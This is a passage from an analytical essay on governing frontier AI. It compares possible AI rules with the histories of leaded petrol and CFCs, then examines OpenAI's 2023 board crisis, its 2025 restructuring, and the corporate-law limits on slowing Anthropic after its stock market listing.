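Ethyl's owners also claimed to have no alternative. That April, Midgley told chemists that lead was the only available material that worked, but in 1922 he had written that alcohol and benzene also reduced knock. Kovarik quotes a September 1925 letter in which Howard called benzene blends equal or superior to Ethyl's petrol.

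At the end of the conference, Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 men in seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. The president of the American Public Health Association also thought there was too little evidence of harm, so the finding can't fairly be attributed to industry influence alone. The committee warned that wider use might be dangerous and urged Congress to fund further studies. The government never carried them out, and Ethyl ran the later research itself.

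For the next 40 years, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, and his colleagues. Kehoe taught that people naturally have lead in their bodies and that it harms adults only above 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (μg/dL). Scientists now think no level is safe, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

The first serious challenge came from someone outside the field, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth and found contamination everywhere. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Patterson lost research funding, and members of a university board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to fire him.

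Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, measured lead in children's teeth and found that children with more lead did worse at school. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, which led to an investigation. A law firm representing Ethyl suggested a second one in 1991, and both investigations cleared him.

Leaded petrol became easier to regulate once a powerful company needed to get rid of it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in several exhaust pollutants, and carmakers planned to achieve this with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol for its new cars.

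Older cars would have kept burning leaded petrol for years, so the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also prepared limits on its lead content to protect health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting the limits as young employees whom few colleagues expected to succeed. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job. Opponents warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries, but only one, which was small and old, supposedly closed because of it.

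EPA (1973) announced limits on lead in petrol that would fall from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.6 grams in 1978. The agency issued the rule after an environmental group sued to make it decide. Ethyl and DuPont got the rule thrown out in court, but the full appeals court reinstated it in March 1976. EPA (1985) cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in January 1996.

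When the phase-down began, American children under six averaged 16.5 μg/dL of lead in their blood. By 1996 the average was 3.6. Reducing lead in food and paint also helped, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the decline to petrol, because blood lead fell along with leaded petrol use in many countries. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the deaths in New Jersey.

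### CFCs

CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic, which made them excellent refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it harms people and other living things.

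DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, and at first it responded much as the lead industry had. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), it asked for two or three more years of research and warned of the risk to an $8 billion industry with 200,000 jobs. But it also helped pay for academic studies and promised to stop production if credible research found a serious danger. DuPont later explained that the theory predicted only gradual damage, so there seemed to be time to wait for answers.

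Some of DuPont's customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and other large companies followed. The US government banned most of these uses in 1978, but European governments didn't, and European manufacturers kept selling. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. AI companies fear a similar loss if they slow down alone. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than cancelled out the earlier fall in CFC use, although use would presumably have been even higher without the ban.

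Interest then faded. Scientists lowered their estimates of the damage, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes. The company had found several, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. They couldn't yet say whether CFCs had caused it, but the hole frightened people in a way that a slow decline hadn't. DuPont's scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company publicly backed international limits.

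Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's commercial interests explain much of the change. CFCs had become a low-profit business with too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. A producer that sold half as much gas at seven times the price would have three and a half times the revenue. A DuPont manager said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that the industry makes its money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

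Customers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they wouldn't pay it while cheap CFCs were on sale. DuPont therefore needed governments to restrict CFCs, at home and abroad. Its support for a treaty depended on US officials making sure European producers wouldn't gain an advantage.

Countries signed that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. At first it required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped exporting to them. The treaty also provided for limits on trade in products containing CFCs. A country that refused to join in the hope of attracting CFC factories would therefore lose many of its customers. Every country has since joined.

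In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, a business worth $600 million a year. Its chairman had ruled this out three weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but DuPont had worked out the advantages of switching two years earlier.

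In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. According to the UN Environment Programme, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty bans, including CFCs.

Greenpeace argued in *Du Pont* that the chemical industry had always meant to control the market for replacements. Someone who judged the treaty only by who profited, as Stigler recommended, might conclude that the industry had acquired it. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call it captured on those grounds, because it moved policy towards the public interest. DuPont also didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits and limited some substitutes, and electronics manufacturers found ways to do without CFCs before DuPont had a replacement to sell them.

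### What differed, and what AI has

Both products had substitutes long before governments acted, but the two cases differed in who stood to profit from the substitutes. Many companies could sell alcohol or benzene, whereas Ethyl's owners controlled the lead additive. The biggest CFC producers were also best placed to make the replacements. The later rules on leaded petrol fit this pattern too, since they came soon after General Motors began to need unleaded fuel. But in both cases, commercial interest wouldn't have been enough without new scientific evidence and governments willing to act on it.

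The two kinds of harm also called for different agreements. A country could protect its own children by banning leaded petrol, whatever its neighbours did, but banning CFCs gave it little protection if other countries kept making them. AI is closer to CFCs, because a dangerous system in one country could harm people everywhere.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitutes** | Known in the 1920s, but less profitable for Ethyl's owners | Known by about 1980, and profitable for large producers under a ban | No safer product that does the same work |
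| **Producers** | Few additive makers, many refiners | Fewer than six major ones | Few at the frontier, with others months behind |
| **Visible harm** | Poisoned workers, but public harm was hard to see | The ozone hole | Some incidents, but the worst harms are forecasts |
| **Rules for every competitor** | National | A worldwide treaty | No worldwide treaty |
| **Penalty for staying outside** | None | Trade restrictions | None tied to a treaty |

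The small number of frontier AI companies would make a rule easier to enforce, though developers a few months behind could take the customers of any company that withdrew. A bigger obstacle is that AI, unlike CFCs, has no substitute. The nearest equivalent would be AI that is just as useful and that its developers know how to control. If one company learned to build it before the others, that company would have the same reason to support strict rules that DuPont had.

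Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy" and recommend that regulators look for them. Stigler's theory suggests caution, because a licence that only the largest AI companies could afford might protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

The Hugging Face incident gave the public something concrete to worry about, but it injured nobody. Governments acted before they were certain about the ozone hole, so they may not need certainty about AI either. However, scientists could check their ozone models against measurements, while there is no agreed way to measure how close AI is to causing a disaster.

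AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products, since outsiders can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. Unlike Ethyl's leaders, theirs openly discuss the dangers. But an evaluator who let a company veto publication of its findings would be in the same position as the Bureau of Mines in 1924.

US export controls seriously disadvantage China by keeping advanced chips from it, but there is no AI treaty that China could join to have them lifted. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could escape the treaty's trade restrictions by accepting the same limits as everyone else. An AI agreement could copy this by letting members trade chips only with one another. It would work best if all the main chip-making countries joined, and it would weaken as outsiders learned to make their own chips.

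The comparison with CFCs fails most clearly on how much the companies depend on the product. CFCs were one mature and not very profitable business among many at DuPont, while frontier AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is growing fast. Also, no government thought CFCs would decide a war. Finally, officials could measure CFCs by the tonne, but counting chips is a less reliable way to track AI because better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model.

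Regulators also have less time with AI than they had with CFCs. The Montreal Protocol began with a partial cut, and its members tightened it as the evidence improved. They could do this because ozone loss builds up over decades and the layer can recover. AI models improve within months, so a treaty that took 13 years would probably come too late. If it took a disaster to convince everyone, there might be no chance to tighten the rules afterwards.

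## OpenAI's board and safety teams, 2023 to 2025

A company's board can act in a day, without the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. OpenAI's directors were unusually free to do so because they answered to a charity rather than to shareholders. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within five days.

### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Donations couldn't pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.

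OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But such a high cap matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable. An investor who has made five times their money still wants growth as much as any other shareholder.

The board's duties were also unusual. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone.

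The charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. No other large AI company has made this promise. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to a promise to reduce enmity to zero. If the leading developer believed the promise, it could take complete precautions without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. No rival could enforce the promise, and OpenAI has never publicly invoked it.

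### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Four of the six directors had made the decision:

- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist;
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur;
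- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University.

All but Sutskever were independent directors, who held no shares in OpenAI. The four also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chairman. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but heard about the dismissal only just before the public did. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman quit within hours. Three others left the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

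Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati, who also wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

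The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale might have collapsed without Altman.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined him. The share sale later went ahead.

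The dismissal slowed OpenAI very little. The company postponed its store for customised chatbots from November to January, but it is not known to have cancelled any training run.

### Why formal control wasn't enough

The directors legally controlled OpenAI's contracts, name and models, but they couldn't make employees stay. California, where OpenAI is based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft had the computers those employees needed and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. If 700 people had left, OpenAI would have kept about 9% of its staff, and few investors would have wanted to fund it.

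Employees who quit over a board's decision normally have to find new jobs one by one, and they lose their colleagues and perhaps some of their shares. Microsoft's offer removed most of these drawbacks, as long as nearly everybody went. This made the employees' position similar to the assurance game. Few would have wanted to leave by themselves, but once hundreds had signed, staying behind looked worse than leaving. Some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, some for the money and some because their colleagues had, but nobody can tell from the number of signatures how many had each motive.

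According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position has some basis in OpenAI's charter, which counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others to achieve it. But if OpenAI had been destroyed, the same people would have continued its research at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to humanity.

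Sutskever later testified that the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend. A merger would have come close to what the charter promised, since the two companies would have stopped competing. It didn't happen, and even if it had, OpenAI's staff could still have gone to Microsoft instead of Anthropic.

### Poor preparation, and a dispute that wasn't plainly about pace

The directors might have kept more support if they had prepared better. They gave the staff almost no explanation and chose an interim chief executive who didn't back them. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but without a full inquiry, without hearing Altman's side and without expecting the upheaval that followed.

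WilmerHale also found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Shear had written that the board didn't remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, and the directors who commissioned the review held their seats under the settlement that brought Altman back.

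Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The directors kept their plans secret because they thought he would undermine them if he found out. Much of their evidence came from a 52-page memo by Sutskever, who testified that most of his material came from Murati. That probably made the evidence harder to publish, especially once Sutskever and Murati wanted Altman back.

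If Toner is right, safety did matter indirectly, because a board can't judge whether a release is safe when it can't trust what managers tell it. But the directors never asked the staff to accept slower research in return for less risk. The revolt therefore doesn't show how employees would react to a delay that their safety researchers publicly supported.

Better preparation might have divided the staff or given the board more time. Even then, Microsoft could have hired whoever left, so the board would still have needed a large part of the staff on its side.

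### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team's first major experiment replaced the human supervisor with a weak AI model and the superhuman AI with a stronger one. Researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This was better than the weaker model but well below what GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers.

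Research like this needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. If OpenAI's computing power then grew fivefold, the team's share would be only 4% of the total. It was also unclear whether the team would have that full fifth throughout the four years or have to spread a smaller amount over them.

Half a dozen people, speaking anonymously, told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike, who was in a good position to know, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute these accounts.

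Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed their team, less than a year after creating it, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. In October it also closed a group that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Some other researchers left over safety, and OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged them from criticising the company.

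The team's leaders couldn't make anyone provide the chips they asked for. No outsider had a right to check whether OpenAI kept its promise, and giving the team chips left fewer for ChatGPT and the next model. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning, so his departure strengthened a competitor's safety work but didn't noticeably slow OpenAI.

### The conversion of 2025

The old structure had also made it harder to raise money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed to invest $40 billion in OpenAI, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing the cap on returns. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

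OpenAI couldn't easily do this without the cooperation of Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, this meant all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Bonta supervises charitable assets in California.

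A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". By the time it replied, OpenAI had given in to pressure from the attorneys general and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, the cap on investors' returns ended, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's at about $135 billion.

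| Shareholder in October 2025 | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

These percentages have probably fallen since then, because OpenAI has sold new shares. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's value reaches a certain milestone.

The change made the Foundation richer right away but may have cost it a lot in the long run. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received everything left after investors had earned their maximum. Now it gets about a quarter of the gains, however large they are. The old arrangement would therefore have been worth most if AGI produced extreme wealth. Critics told Fortune (2025) that the conversion could turn profits meant for a charitable purpose into private wealth for investors, founders and employees.

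### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the conversion in return for a list of commitments. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the terms:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It holds this right through special shares, called Class N.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
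- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company. The chair can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

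The attorneys general had also warned OpenAI in September about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports. The California agreement commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers.

These powers are in some ways more useful than those of the 2023 board. Toner complained that directors didn't know what the company was doing, and the committee's chair now has a right to much of that information. Stopping one release is also a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, so employees are less likely to revolt.

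Under the agreement, the committee has explicit power to halt the release of a model or system, but not its development. It can oversee how OpenAI develops models, and it has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Whether it could stop a training run, or keep researchers from using an unreleased model to build its successor, might depend on how a court interpreted that broader right. As the earlier example of the delayed release showed, stopping only the sale of a model may not slow development at all.

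The Foundation's independence is also limited. At first, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, could also sit on the company's board. After a year, the agreements require only one more to stay off it. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares, and with them its control, if its directors agree. Bonta would get advance notice, but the agreement doesn't give him an automatic veto.

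Critics disagreed about how much this achieved. The campaign group Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions, and its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

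Weissman's objection is serious, since the nonprofit's one dramatic use of its power, in 2023, failed. But the attorneys general preserved that power when OpenAI planned to end it. They succeeded where the board failed because OpenAI needed their cooperation to get its funding, and employees couldn't get around them by changing jobs. Their review took just over a year and settled who controls OpenAI, not how fast its research may go.

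### What happened to the charter's promise

Delaware also required the new company to follow the principles in OpenAI's charter, and California required it to publish them. The promise to stop competing is one of those principles, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

Two months earlier, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had set out a new list without it. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation could produce a coordinated slowdown, but his statement is less specific than a promise to help whoever is ahead.

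OpenAI has loosened other commitments. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings by the time it restructured. For years, its contract with Microsoft also provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause apparently ended in April 2026, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who followed it through successive announcements.

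None of this changes the legal powers the Foundation kept, but they matter only if its directors are willing to use them. OpenAI has since cancelled the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have done so without an order from the Foundation.

### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed stock market listing

Musk, one of OpenAI's first donors and later the founder of a competing AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion. He argued that OpenAI's shift towards profit showed that Altman and Brockman had deceived him when he donated. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI's new structure stayed in place, so the attorneys general's conditions remain the main legal limits on it.

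OpenAI then prepared to sell shares to the public and confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June. Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026. He told Fortune that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He added that OpenAI felt no pressure to hurry.

The possible delay to OpenAI's listing may also have a financial explanation. In June, The Decoder summarised a New York Times report that Altman had refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion, and that this seemed to be the main reason for the possible delay. Both reasons may be real, but the financial one came before the Hugging Face incident became public in July.

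OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. It has cut the target for its current private funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and lowered the valuation it wants from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the cuts to weaker investor demand than OpenAI had expected.

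Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI could use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue to triple in 2027, to $105 billion. If the Foundation ordered a long halt, it would risk that growth while the company still needed investors to cover its losses. Investors couldn't outvote the Foundation on safety, but they could refuse to provide more money.

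## Anthropic's stock market listing and what shareholders can force

Shareholders who dislike a slowdown can refuse to invest more money. They can also sue the directors, vote them out or sell their shares to somebody who will. Anthropic has had public shareholders since its November listing, which raised about $119.5 billion according to Anthropic (2026). That total counts the extra shares that its banks had an option to buy and $26 billion of shares that it sold privately to seven technology companies.

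### Do directors have to maximise profit?

People who think so usually cite a Michigan case, Dodge v. Ford Motor Company (1919). The company had a surplus of about $112 million in 1916 when Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and made the company pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the company from building a huge new factory, because judges "are not business experts".

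Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's courts matter more to it. Their nearest equivalent case is eBay v. Newmark (2010). eBay owned about 28% of Craigslist, a classified advertising site that let people post most advertisements for free. The two men who controlled the rest adopted a measure to deter eBay from buying more shares, saying it would protect Craigslist's culture of public service. The court cancelled the measure, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation can't openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. It didn't order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements.

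Ford and the Craigslist directors damaged their own cases by saying that shareholders' returns weren't the point. The business judgment rule usually protects directors who give a business reason. Under the rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. A shareholder has to disprove one of these or show a conflict of interest.

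The reason doesn't have to be very good. In Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because the team's president wouldn't install lights for night games, supposedly because he considered baseball a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case. It thought a pleasant neighbourhood might be good for the team in the long run.

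An AI company could defend a safety delay in the same way. Suppose that delaying a model by six months would cost $5 billion in profit, and that releasing it now has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $400 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss from the accident is $8 billion, so the delay is good for shareholders. A court would ask whether the directors had looked into the matter and believed what they said, but it wouldn't check the 2% estimate itself.

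The defence is weaker when most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.1% and the accident would destroy the whole company, worth $1.5 trillion. The expected loss is $1.5 billion, less than the profit from releasing the model. The accident might also kill a million people, but directors of an ordinary corporation can count those deaths only as far as they affect its long-term value. They would probably still win in court if they chose to wait, since nobody can prove that the chance is 0.1% and not 1%. But if they believed the 0.1% estimate, their duty to shareholders would favour release.

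Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee safety. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), because the directors allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The ruling gives an AI company's directors a good reason to set up a safety committee, but much less reason to slow down.

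Large investors might have a broader reason to want caution, because they own shares in nearly every company and would lose money if one of them severely damaged the economy. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, a Meta shareholder argued that directors must consider their shareholders' other investments. A Delaware court rejected that argument in 2024, ruling that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in the directors' own company.

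### Losing the vote, or the company

Directors of an ordinary listed company have more to fear from a shareholder vote than from a lawsuit. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded larger investors to replace three of the company's twelve directors, partly over the company's plans for climate change. Shareholders can therefore push for restraint as well as speed, depending on what the biggest funds want.

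A slowdown that lowered the share price could also attract a buyer. Directors don't have to accept a high offer, and in 2011 a Delaware court let the board of Airgas, an industrial gas company, keep blocking one. But once directors decide to sell control of the company, they must seek the best price reasonably available under Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986). If the highest bidder planned to close the safety team, the directors generally couldn't take a lower offer for that reason.

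ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing such a high offer would have breached their duties. The Airgas case suggests that they had more freedom to refuse than Gadinis says, at least before they agreed to sell. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered the effect on public debate even while choosing a buyer.

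### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware created this type of company in 2013. Its directors must weigh other people's interests as well as shareholders', so in the example of the accident that kills a million people, they could consider the deaths themselves, not only their effect on shareholders.

The law protects directors who strike this balance. If they are informed and have no conflict of interest, they have done their duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve the decision. That standard would protect almost any safety delay, as well as a decision to race if the directors could explain how racing served humanity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Few cases give guidance, because the listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are all much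 smaller than Anthropic.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about 24,100 shares at $83 each. A rich critic of AI who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast, or a hedge fund that thinks it is moving too slowly, could quickly buy enough shares to sue, but either would probably lose.

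Members of the public can't bring such a case, because under the law directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the company's purpose. Someone injured by an AI system could still sue for the injury, but couldn't ask a court to make the directors weigh safety differently. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general has the power over it that Delaware's and California's had over OpenAI's conversion. How the directors use their freedom depends mostly on who appoints them.

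### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's main innovation was to add a trust to the basic public benefit corporation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic has since added a special share for its founders and votes for its employees. Its October 2026 prospectus set out five classes of stock, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same terms two days before trading began.

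| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
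| **N** | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote fills the other three. The founders can choose those three by themselves because they hold 50.1% of that vote, and issuing more shares doesn't dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

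Amazon and Google have even less say, although they are two of the largest outside owners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in shares that carry no vote on general matters.

Public shareholders could gain influence if the founders disagreed or left. A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's shares could decide the matter. The share also disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four.

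The trust has five trustees when full, and had four at the time of the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four is mainly known for work on AI safety. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

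### If the trust and the founders disagreed

Suppose the trustees wanted Anthropic to slow down and the founders didn't. The trustees couldn't simply order it. Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees ask their four directors to support a delay, and replace any who refuse.
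2. The four outvote the three whom the founders chose, and tell Dario Amodei to stop a training run.
3. If he refuses, they dismiss him as chief executive. He could keep his seat on the board, because the founders' votes fill it.

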